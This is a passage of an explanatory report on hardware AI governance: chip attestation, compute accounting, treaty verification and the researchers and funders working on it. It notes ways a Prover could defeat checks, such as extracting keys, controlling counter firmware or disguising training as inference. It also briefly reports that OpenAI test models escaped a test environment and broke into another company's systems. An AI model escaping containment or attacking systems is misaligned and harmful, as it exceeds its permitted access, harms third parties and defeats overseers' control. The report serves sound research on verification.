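# Hardware AI governance: using chip expertise to verify rules on advanced AI

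## What must a reader know about AI chips and verification?

Hardware AI governance is a research field that combines chip engineering and policy analysis. Its researchers study how governments, companies or treaty partners could use computer hardware to check whether others are following rules on advanced AI, and in some cases to stop violations. A rule might require developers to report very large training runs, or bar certain buyers from owning the fastest chips. Checking either rule requires finding out what is happening inside data centers that belong to someone else. "Compute" is the usual term in this literature for computing capacity and for the amount of calculation done with it.

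### From one chip to a data centre

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. The program makes a prediction for each example in a batch, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this a great many times. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests, with the weights held fixed.

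Answering one query takes very little computing compared with a training run, but the total across all queries is large. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference, which means running trained models to produce answers. A rule that covered only training would miss roughly half of such a company's chips.

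Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding numbers with a decimal point. One such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text would need about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is just below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU AI Act presumes "high impact capabilities" and adds duties (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

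FLOP, a count of operations, is easily confused with FLOP per second, a measure of speed. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reporting for clusters with fast networking and speeds above 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10²⁵ operations in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, though real jobs run well below full speed.

No single chip could do this in a useful time or hold a leading model's weights in its memory, so developers split the work across many chips. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for this arithmetic. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another. Several AI chips sit in a server with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. These parts contain firmware, low-level software that starts the hardware and controls its basic functions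 before any AI program loads. Firmware is stored on the device.

Servers are mounted in racks, and networks join the racks into a cluster, meaning any amount of compute that works as a single system. NVIDIA's *Vera Rubin Platform* links 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in one rack. Links within a rack are much faster than links between racks. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists 3.6 terabytes a second per GPU within the rack and 0.2 terabytes (1.6 terabits) between racks. Chips in a training run must exchange results after every step, so their traffic is one thing an inspector could record.

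A data centre is the building, or group of neighbouring buildings, that houses all this. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, as the largest known AI data centre in November 2026. Its computing equipment draws 1,246 megawatts and has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia GPU commonly used as a unit of comparison.

### Why compute offers a point of control

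Someone who wants to govern AI could target its data, algorithms, people or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument for targeting compute. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone publishes them, anyone can easily copy them. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, for example, and failed. A chip, however, is a physical object that one party cannot use while another party's job occupies it, and whoever holds it can disconnect it.

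Compute is "excludable", meaning that people can be prevented from using it, though this is harder after the chips are sold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics are indirect evidence, but press reports also describe large illicit shipments.

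Large installations are also hard to hide. They need construction permits, grid connections and rows of chillers, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says the cooling equipment is what makes them identifiable in satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a small team using such images and public documents had covered 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. A government with its own satellites and inspectors could presumably find more.

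Sastry and colleagues concede that an operator might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. They also raise the more basic problem that a picture of a building does not show which models run there, or whether the machines are doing AI work at all. Most of the technical proposals in this field are meant to address this second problem.

The third advantage is that chips can be counted, which is different from counting what they have done. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips into H100 equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. A seventh-generation TPU comes to about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million. The method relies on paper specifications, and most of the estimates are uncertain by about a factor of two, but this is still far more precise than anyone can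 be about talent or ideas.

Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures for how much computation they use, and none has an independent technical means of checking them. The threshold in the EU rule is also fixed, while the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months.

Finally, few firms make the hardware. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Sastry and colleagues found that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines. One contract manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced AI chips. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's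 SMIC. Those shares cover all kinds of chips, including those for phones. TSMC's share of advanced chips is probably higher; it was about 90% in 2020.

Chip design has become somewhat less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs above 90%, but that figure excludes chips that are not GPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's TPUs amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of the world total when calculated from the same page's numbers.

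Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. A handful of governments could therefore require a new security feature in almost every advanced chip, and inspectors would find that a few companies hold most of the world's stock.

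Governing compute does not address every AI risk. One copy of a finished model runs on relatively few chips, so a thief who steals the weights can run it undetected. Sastry and colleagues see this as a reason to monitor development as well as use, since the large training run comes before the copies. They also accept that other policies must address some specialised models with military or biological uses that never needed a large cluster.

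### How one party can check another's claim

Researchers borrow two terms from cryptography to describe verification. The Prover operates a cluster of chips covered by a rule and must show that it complies, and the Verifier checks the Prover's claims. The Prover need not be the AI developer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, so the party with physical control of the chips would often be a cloud company such as Microsoft or Google.

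Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the Verifier's task in two. For declared workloads (jobs such as training runs), the Verifier has to confirm that the Prover produced the models and outputs as it claims, and that they have the properties the rule demands. The Verifier must also gain confidence that there are no undeclared workloads, either on spare machines in a known data centre or in a hidden data centre. The second task is necessary because even a perfect check of a declared workload gives no information about undeclared ones.

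The basic verification tools are easiest to understand when applied to a small claim, such as "this chip is running the approved firmware." Two of these tools come from ordinary cryptography.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. With the widely used SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. The same input always produces the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. This makes a hash commitment possible, in which a Prover hands over the hash of a large log file today and keeps the file private. If the Prover shows the file next year and the hash still matches, nobody has altered the file in between.

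A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret approved a particular message. In a toy example, the fingerprint is the number 4, the chip's private key is 7, and its public key, which everyone can see, is the pair 3 and 33. To sign, the chip raises 4 to the 7th power, which is 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 16, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4 again. If the fingerprint had been 5, the check would have failed. This algorithm is RSA, whose spread the US government failed to prevent. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and no known computer can work out the private key from the public one.

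With these two tools the check on the firmware goes as follows.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a private key inside the chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. Whenever the chip powers up, a small piece of permanent code runs before anything else. It hashes the firmware and stores the result where later software cannot change it.
3. The Verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
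4. The chip joins this number to the stored hash, signs the two together and sends them back. The signed statement is an attestation.
5. The Verifier checks the signature with the public key, looks for its own random number, and compares the hash with that of the approved firmware.

If the Prover has swapped the firmware, the hash in the last step is wrong. If it types in the correct hash by hand, it has no key to sign it with. If it replays last month's attestation, the random number won't match.

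The remaining attacks target the permanent code or the key. If the Prover extracts the key from the chip, or someone tampered with the design before manufacture, every step above still succeeds but the result is worthless. The later checks all depend on a component called the root of trust. They assume that it behaves correctly and don't test whether it does.

The attestation in this example also covers only firmware, so a chip with correct firmware can still run a forbidden training job. Evidence about the job itself requires additional technology, such as a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator. Another option is to do the hashing outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out of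 a data centre. The Prover must later show that its declared workloads match this record.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Proposals with similar names can do different jobs. Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into three functions. Monitoring records what happens, verification confirms a claim, and enforcement prevents a breach (Ansari also counts penalties as enforcement). Suppose a rule says that no training run may exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. A counter on each chip that logs operations is monitoring. It supports verification if the chip signs the count and the Verifier uses it to test the Prover's statement that the run stayed below the limit. A chip that stops at the limit is enforcement.

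Monitoring is the most advanced of the three, but a record proves little by itself. Data centres already meter their electricity, and a large training run produces a long, steady, high load, as does a climate simulation. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Software that also uses network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but on systems whose users were not trying to deceive it. Nvidia's H100 has operation counters, but they were meant for debugging and firmware can access them, so an operator who controls the firmware may control the count.

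Under verification, the Prover can still break the rule and accept the consequences. It can also refuse to take part, though Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define refusal as a violation in itself. Enforcement shifts power more sharply. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a version in which a security module on the chip blocks it from working without a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews from time to time. Whoever issues the keys can switch off someone else's data centre, so Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such step.

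Companies already use the basic technologies for verifying AI chips every day. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes how Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run. Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centres. Google wants an accurate result from that check, but a Prover under an AI rule may want the check to fail without anyone noticing. The Prover also has the chip on its premises, along with the time, money and engineers to attack it. CNAS says makers do not typically design the commercial versions of these technologies to withstand such an attacker.

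## Which policy problems is the hardware meant to solve?

Export-control officers, domestic regulators, rival governments, and companies that buy and sell AI services all want evidence about what AI chips are doing. They differ in how much evidence they need and in how hard the other side will try to mislead them.

| Problem | Claim to check | Who doubts it | What must stay secret | Evidence that would be enough |
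|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing export controls | The chips are at the declared site, with the declared user, doing permitted work | The exporting government, and sometimes the seller | The buyer's data and models | A rough location for each chip, and grounds to investigate when something looks wrong |
| Showing a regulator that a developer followed the rules | The developer ran the required tests on the model it released | The regulator | Model weights, training data and methods | A signed test result tied to the released model |
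| Agreements between rival states | No party is training or running AI that the agreement forbids | The other governments | Commercial secrets, military and intelligence work, and sometimes the chips' location | Records that match every declared job, and an account of all remaining chips |
| Wide access without intrusive oversight | The supplier provides the promised model, and the customer is not misusing it | Customers, suppliers and governments | The supplier's weights and the customer's data | A signed answer to an agreed question, with no other information attached |

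### Four problems, four standards of proof

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough to build one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces the controls, has a small budget and outdated technology.

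*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) divides the export claim into location, user and use. A chip can pass on location and still fail on the other two, for example if it stays in an approved data centre abroad while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. The US Commerce Department moved against such rentals on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

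Avellar looks for methods that BIS or exporters could introduce within about a year. The methods for checking who uses the chips and for what are mostly paperwork. An exporter can search corporate filings for hidden owners, or compare a customer's declared use with its actual line of business. Inspectors can visit sites, but visits are expensive. A video tour costs less, but an operator could stage it or fake the pictures with AI. The first problem hardware helps with is checking where chips are, which is the subject of the US Chip Security Act.

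The standard of proof for exports is fairly low. Avellar considers a method worthwhile if it makes evasion harder, even if a determined smuggler could still beat it, because investigators can follow up on suspicious cases. Better evidence might also allow looser rules. Baker and colleagues point out that the US controls sales of high-end chips to more than a dozen countries, which affects harmless buyers as well as military ones. If sellers could show how their customers used the chips, the government might not need to restrict whole countries.

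A domestic regulator has legal power over the developer but still depends heavily on what the developer reports. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, states that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks.

Suppose a rule requires developers, before they release a new model widely, to test its ability to help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. An outside tester currently needs access to the model, which may be the company's most valuable property. The tester still cannot be confident that the company left the model unchanged afterwards, according to an essay in *The Launch Sequence*, a collection from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. A chip with suitable security features could run the test, hash the weights, and sign the hash together with the score. The regulator could later check the signed hash against the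 hash of the model running on the chips that serve customers. Even harmless changes to the weights would alter the hash, so the regulator would also have to decide which updates need a new test.

Such a record would show that the developer ran the test, but not that the model is safe. The UN Board notes that researchers cannot yet reliably verify the inner workings of these models for outsiders. Similarly, Baker and colleagues point out that a Verifier may confirm that a model scored below a rule's limit without knowing whether that limit addresses the danger.

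People could do much of this job without new hardware. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to the arrangement. The UN Board describes another approach, in which a developer notifies the government before a large training run and the cloud company confirms the notice before providing the chips. A developer could avoid this by renting chips in another country. The Board considers hardware particularly attractive where the parties cannot find an auditor they all trust.

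Rival states are usually in that position. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* (2026) considers a modest agreement under which the US and China would declare any training run above a set amount of compute in advance and allow monitoring of it. Both could keep developing AI with less reason to fear a surprise, but each would have to assume that the other might use its engineers and intelligence services to cheat.

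The states would also have more to hide than a company does. An army that relies on AI chips won't want an adversary to know where they all are. Information that proves compliance can also help an attacker, a problem researchers call the transparency-security tradeoff. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the security apparatus protecting his regime. The Verifier of a treaty therefore needs much stronger evidence than an export officer does, but has to get it while seeing much less.

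The fourth problem is how to spread AI more widely while still supervising it. IFP argues that governments now have to choose between leaving powerful AI unsupervised and supervising it in ways that invade privacy. It compares the AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when sellers knew how far a car had travelled and buyers had to guess. Hardware could let a developer prove how much compute went into a model, or let a data-centre company prove that nobody altered a customer's computing job. It could also let a customer prove, without handing over its data, that it had not misused a model.

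Purely mathematical methods could in theory prove some of these claims on ordinary chips. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. IFP thinks these methods require far too much computation for AI at present. It proposes a three-year, $30 million programme to build a hardware prototype, which it doubts the market would produce by itself.

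The odometer comparison makes the task look easier than it is. An odometer only measures distance, but someone has to define "misuse" before any device can check for it. IFP's design could enforce rules as well as verify them. Whether customers found it less intrusive than an inspector would depend on who set the rules and who could change them.

### What a complete check has to cover

Much of the technical work is the same for all four problems. Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, argue that verifying most rules on AI means identifying the models, data and code that somebody used and then running tests on them. They consider only jobs that occupy thousands of AI chips for several months, and they split the Verifier's work on declared and undeclared computing into four subgoals.

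- 1A: The Prover has described its declared workloads correctly. The stated code and data really produced the stated model, and that model really produced the stated outputs.
- 1B: The declared models, data and code comply with the rule, for instance because the model passed a required test.
- 2A: The declared workloads account for all the use of known AI data centres, so that no forbidden job is running beside them.
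- 2B: Nobody has a hidden AI data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used to break the rule.

If verification fails at one point, success at the others can be worthless. For example, if the Verifier skips 1A, the Prover can submit a harmless model for testing and keep the dangerous one.

In a known data centre, the Verifier can calculate how much chip time is unaccounted for by subtracting the time matched to declared jobs from the total available. A cluster of 10,000 chips has a million chip-days available in 100 days. If the Verifier can match 950,000 of them to declared jobs, the remaining 50,000 equal 500 chips working for the whole period. That may be too few to matter under the rule, and matching more chip-days would lower the figure further.

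The Verifier can't do this sum for hidden data centres unless it knows how many chips exist. Factory and sales records are a starting point, but a state might have a secret factory, or smuggled chips that aren't in any record. Verifying a treaty and enforcing export controls both depend on knowing where the chips went. Avellar suggests that export controls could test the methods a future international agreement would need.

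A regulator concerned with a single model, or a customer who wants to know which model is answering, might need only 1A and 1B. A treaty between rivals requires all four. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, some of which rely on people. They expect that states could circumvent the technical layers until research has advanced considerably.

### Could states check an AI treaty?

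The most detailed answer comes from *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford paper by Harack, Trager and colleagues. It examines what kinds of AI agreement states could verify, and how soon. The 27 authors reviewed research in cryptography, machine learning and international relations, and held informal discussions across those fields. They ran no experiments, so their findings are informed judgements about feasibility.

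They made the problem deliberately hard with four assumptions:

- Developers can spread a training run over many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so a Verifier has to check small sites as well as large ones.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so the same chips will produce far more capable models.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail.

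A scheme that works under all four assumptions should also work in easier conditions. The assumptions are pessimistic about technology and secrecy, but the forecasts still depend on governments making a serious effort.

The results vary by type of agreement. States could already verify a project in which they pool resources for a shared goal, because members could see what the joint institution does. They could also share knowledge or chips under roughly the same conditions as in civilian nuclear energy, where the sender has to accept some risk of misuse. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort (elsewhere they say "a few years"). For a joint system to detect and respond to AI emergencies, they say only "maybe", even after five years.

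Their scheme for data centres has two parts. One is narrow-purpose verification equipment inside each Prover's data centre. The other is a neutral data centre that the parties build, inspect and guard together. It would work roughly like this:

1. As the Prover's chips work, the system produces hash commitments to the data, code and model. The Prover keeps the originals.
2. The Prover later sends the originals, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
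3. Computers there check what they receive against the earlier commitments.
4. The Verifier's tests run on the genuine material inside the neutral data centre. Neither government sees the other's secrets, and only the test results leave.

The commitments in step 1 could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have, or from new equipment on the network cables. States could use both, so that a secret flaw in one would not compromise the whole system. Either way, inspectors would have to examine the hardware beforehand and monitor it continuously, because a hidden cable or an altered chip could bypass the record. Harack and colleagues say that many questions about the network version's difficulty, cost and time remain unanswered.

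Harack and colleagues are much more doubtful about verifying rules on AI in mobile devices, especially weapons. They rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years. A weapon moves around, and its owner has good reason to hide its location and behavior. Rules on small models are also hard to verify, since someone can modify an openly released model on consumer hardware for a few thousand dollars. They therefore prefer agreements about creating large models and supplying chips, much as an earlier agreement might have covered coal and steel instead of tanks.

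The UN Board reports no consensus among experts on whether hardware could provide useful verification between states. Optimists estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it totally impossible. The three publications also share contributors. Harack, Trager, Baker and Miles Brundage all took part in the Board's expert roundtable, and Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford report and Baker's. Their agreement on the general approach is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

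### Why demand rose in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broken into another company's systems. A week later, more than a thousand people at leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to control it. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

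The signatories did not ask for a pause, and their joint statement mentions neither verification nor hardware. They also disagree among themselves. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments that some of them added. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response.

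OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea in statements reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Neither statement explained how anyone would check that a competitor had slowed down.

In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues made verification technology one of seven areas for government action in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, so that parties who distrust each other could reach agreements. They were not sure that slowing AI would be worthwhile, but wanted the option to exist. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the US might begin with domestic rules and extend them abroad later. In his September essay, Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. He says that negotiators must take the difficulty of verification seriously in agreements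 with authoritarian governments.

Governments have been vaguer. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of the talks before the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The aims listed in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* do not include verification. They are to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents.

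After the meeting, Bessent said that both presidents wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. Such a commitment would be very hard to verify, because it concerns the military uses about which Harack and colleagues are most doubtful. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that President Trump also said he and President Xi had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms. These could include verification, but they could equally be limited to a telephone line.

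On 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) made the most direct public case that autumn for US–China verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* argues that verification could widen the range of AI risks on which the two countries cooperate. The team includes Chinese and Western scholars, so there is interest in the subject on both sides.

### Is political will the real obstacle?

Trump said in Shenzhen that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that better chips would change much, since governments that don't want limits won't install the equipment, and those that do might accept imperfect checks.

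*Proving the Negative* illustrates this objection with the 1963 negotiations between the US and the Soviet Union over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the US wanted seven. These numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. A state that expects a lasting lead in AI has a further reason to refuse monitoring, which would warn its rivals and weaken that lead.

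Harack and colleagues accept that AI computing will remain largely unverifiable without political will, but they argue that governments decide what they want partly based on what they can check. Two states may both prefer mutual restraint to a race, yet each will race if it cannot tell whether the other is cheating. Better missile verification helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible, and states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after spending decades solving the problem of verification. Baker and colleagues see the same fear in AI policy, where both American and Chinese lawmakers appear to have retreated from stricter rules to avoid falling behind.

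The 1963 case also partly supports this reply. The treaty the two powers signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection. Politics set the number of inspections each side would accept, but the limits of verification still helped determine what the treaty covered.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers did not expect secret violations to threaten them seriously. States will probably worry more about secret violations of an AI agreement if they think AI will decide military power. But better monitoring could create new objections, because analysts can use detailed records to infer things that the agreement never required anyone to reveal. Verification hardware therefore seems most useful to governments that would accept limits if they could be sure their rivals were complying, and much less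 useful to a government that expects to win the AI race.

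## How do chip engineers and policy researchers work together?

Governments that want to verify a limit on AI can't yet buy the equipment to do it. Someone has to turn a treaty's wording into something a chip can measure, build a device that measures it, and then attack the device to see whether it can be defeated. A small number of people do this work at a university lab, some research institutes and a few engineering firms, and philanthropists have paid for much of it.

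### Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab

The Hardware AI Governance Lab (HAIGL) is a new group at the University of Oxford with two co-directors from different fields. Amro Awad is an associate professor of electrical engineering who works on secure computer architecture, the design of processors and memory that attackers cannot easily read or alter. He has worked at HP Labs, AMD's research division, the chip company MediaTek, and US government laboratories including Los Alamos and Sandia. His page on the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's website, *Amro Awad*, lists papers on protecting GPU memory without using much of its bandwidth. This matters for governance because buyers will resist any security feature that slows their chips.

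The other co-director, Robert Trager, is a social scientist who specialises in international relations and the regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. He also co-leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which hosts HAIGL. Ben Harack co-founded the lab and leads its research. In their treaty study, Harack and his colleagues had already combined designs for secure hardware enclosures with an analysis of political options.

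The lab lists thirteen affiliates: two faculty members, three doctoral students and eight researchers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes their task as turning governance concepts into hardware proposals, and then into early prototypes that show whether the proposals are feasible. They also study how states with little trust in each other could carry out an agreement without interrupting AI systems already in service. An engineer working alone might miss the need to keep those systems running. A mechanism that stops every chip during an inspection could satisfy the inspectors but be unacceptable to the businesses that depend on those chips.

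HAIGL said it expected to release its first "hardware governance design profile" in late 2026, but did not say what the profile would contain. It may be planning something similar to a "protection profile" in computer security, which lists the requirements that any product of a certain type must meet and lets the manufacturer decide how to meet them. As of December 2026, there was no public sign of HAIGL's profile, though a very recent release could have been missed.

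Oxford has published related work in the meantime. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* presents its gateway device as "an actionable design specification", and *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* considers how to detect tampering during chip production. Neither paper includes a prototype, and HAIGL describes prototypes as a later step.

### Who writes, specifies, builds and tests

RAND, a US research institute, has mostly worked on policy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) credits a 2024 paper by Gabriel Kulp and others with proposing licences for AI chips. The 2024 paper also introduced the "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. Both were concepts that engineers still had to develop into finished circuits.

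The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, does similar work. Its researcher Onni Aarne co-wrote *Secure, Governable Chips*, the CNAS report on chip licensing. He also mentored a student project, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025), which reviews existing security standards as groundwork for minimum requirements that data centres could follow.

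The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, specifies its design in more detail. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a complete system that operators could add quickly to existing data centres. It is a working paper, and one of its two stated goals is to find out where other researchers disagree. Cankaya wants colleagues to attack the design "on the drawing board" before anyone attacks a device in the lab, because flaws are much cheaper to fix in a diagram than in a finished device.

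Amodo Design, an engineering company in Sheffield that builds hardware, is making proofs of concept for individual components and prototypes of full verification systems, according to its job advertisement *AI Verification*. It was recruiting governance researchers and technical writers as well as firmware and electrical engineers. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, published in August 2026, the company's head, Tom Milton, mentions a pilot in Sheffield for verifying inference.

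People move between these groups. Naci Cankaya, a HAIGL affiliate, wrote the proposal for MIRI's system. James Petrie, also a HAIGL affiliate, designed one of the main licensing schemes and co-wrote the paper with O'Gara and Kulp. This helps ideas spread, but it also means that when two groups recommend the same design, the same person may have contributed to both recommendations.

None of these groups makes AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to test existing protections on the high-performance chips that developers use for training, but warn that this may be difficult unless the chip designers cooperate. They suggest starting on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Researchers can use an FPGA to check that a mechanism's logic works, but not to test whether a protective case will survive the heat of an AI chip drawing hundreds of watts.

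Testing by outsiders is the least developed part of the work. Milton would like the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) to review the Sheffield pilot and perhaps try to disguise training as inference. He says this could lead to the first public paper on such a scheme with a government collaborator. He thinks attacking the hardware properly would require the kind of expertise that national cyber-security agencies have.

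In *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, Longview Philanthropy offered to fund adversarial testing, including competitions in which one team builds a device and another tries to break it. It required testers of new mechanisms to be able to work closely with the designers. Working closely makes sense while a design is changing every month, but a rival government would eventually want testers with no connection to the designers.

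### Who pays

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises wealthy donors on grants, asked for proposals on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs. A flexHEG is a proposed security processor that would sit with an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case and could check compliance with different rules as policy changes. The fund's *Application Announcement* referred applicants to reports from RAND and CNAS as examples of what such mechanisms might do, so policy reports helped to define the engineering that donors then funded.

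The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists about $4.1 million in recommended grants, with $2.7 million from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, $1 million from the Future of Life Institute and $0.4 million from Blake Borgeson. About three-quarters of the money was for three companies. Earendil had two projects worth $1.342 million together, Amodo received the largest single recommendation at $1.229 million, and TamperSec was recommended $461,000. Most of the rest was for US universities.

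Longview planned to distribute between $2 million and $10 million. Its call for proposals turned policy goals into engineering requirements. Export officials want to know which country a chip is in, so Longview set a target accuracy of roughly 100 to 500 kilometres. It preferred designs that owners could add to existing chips or install as a firmware update, because it wanted mechanisms that could be in use within one to five years. It also offered to fund workshops, since hardware security, cryptography, AI safety and government are "fields that don't typically interact".

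Milton estimates that about 15 engineers in the world work full time on AI verification, on fewer than a dozen projects, and that fewer than three of those have more than five full-time staff. He estimates that total spending so far on technical research aimed at international coordination is below £15 million, and possibly as low as £5 million. These figures are rough, and Milton wants more public money for the field, but the size of the known grants makes them plausible. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya also appeals for more people, especially those with experience in networking, hardware, security or starting companies.

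### From a rule to a requirement

Suppose two countries agree to ban any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a model. Engineers would start by converting this number into chips and days. An H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and might reach 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴, in a real training run.

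- One chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds, or about 3.46 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day.
- The limit is therefore 10²⁶ ÷ (3.46 × 10¹⁹), or about 2.9 million chip-days.
- A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach it in 29 days.

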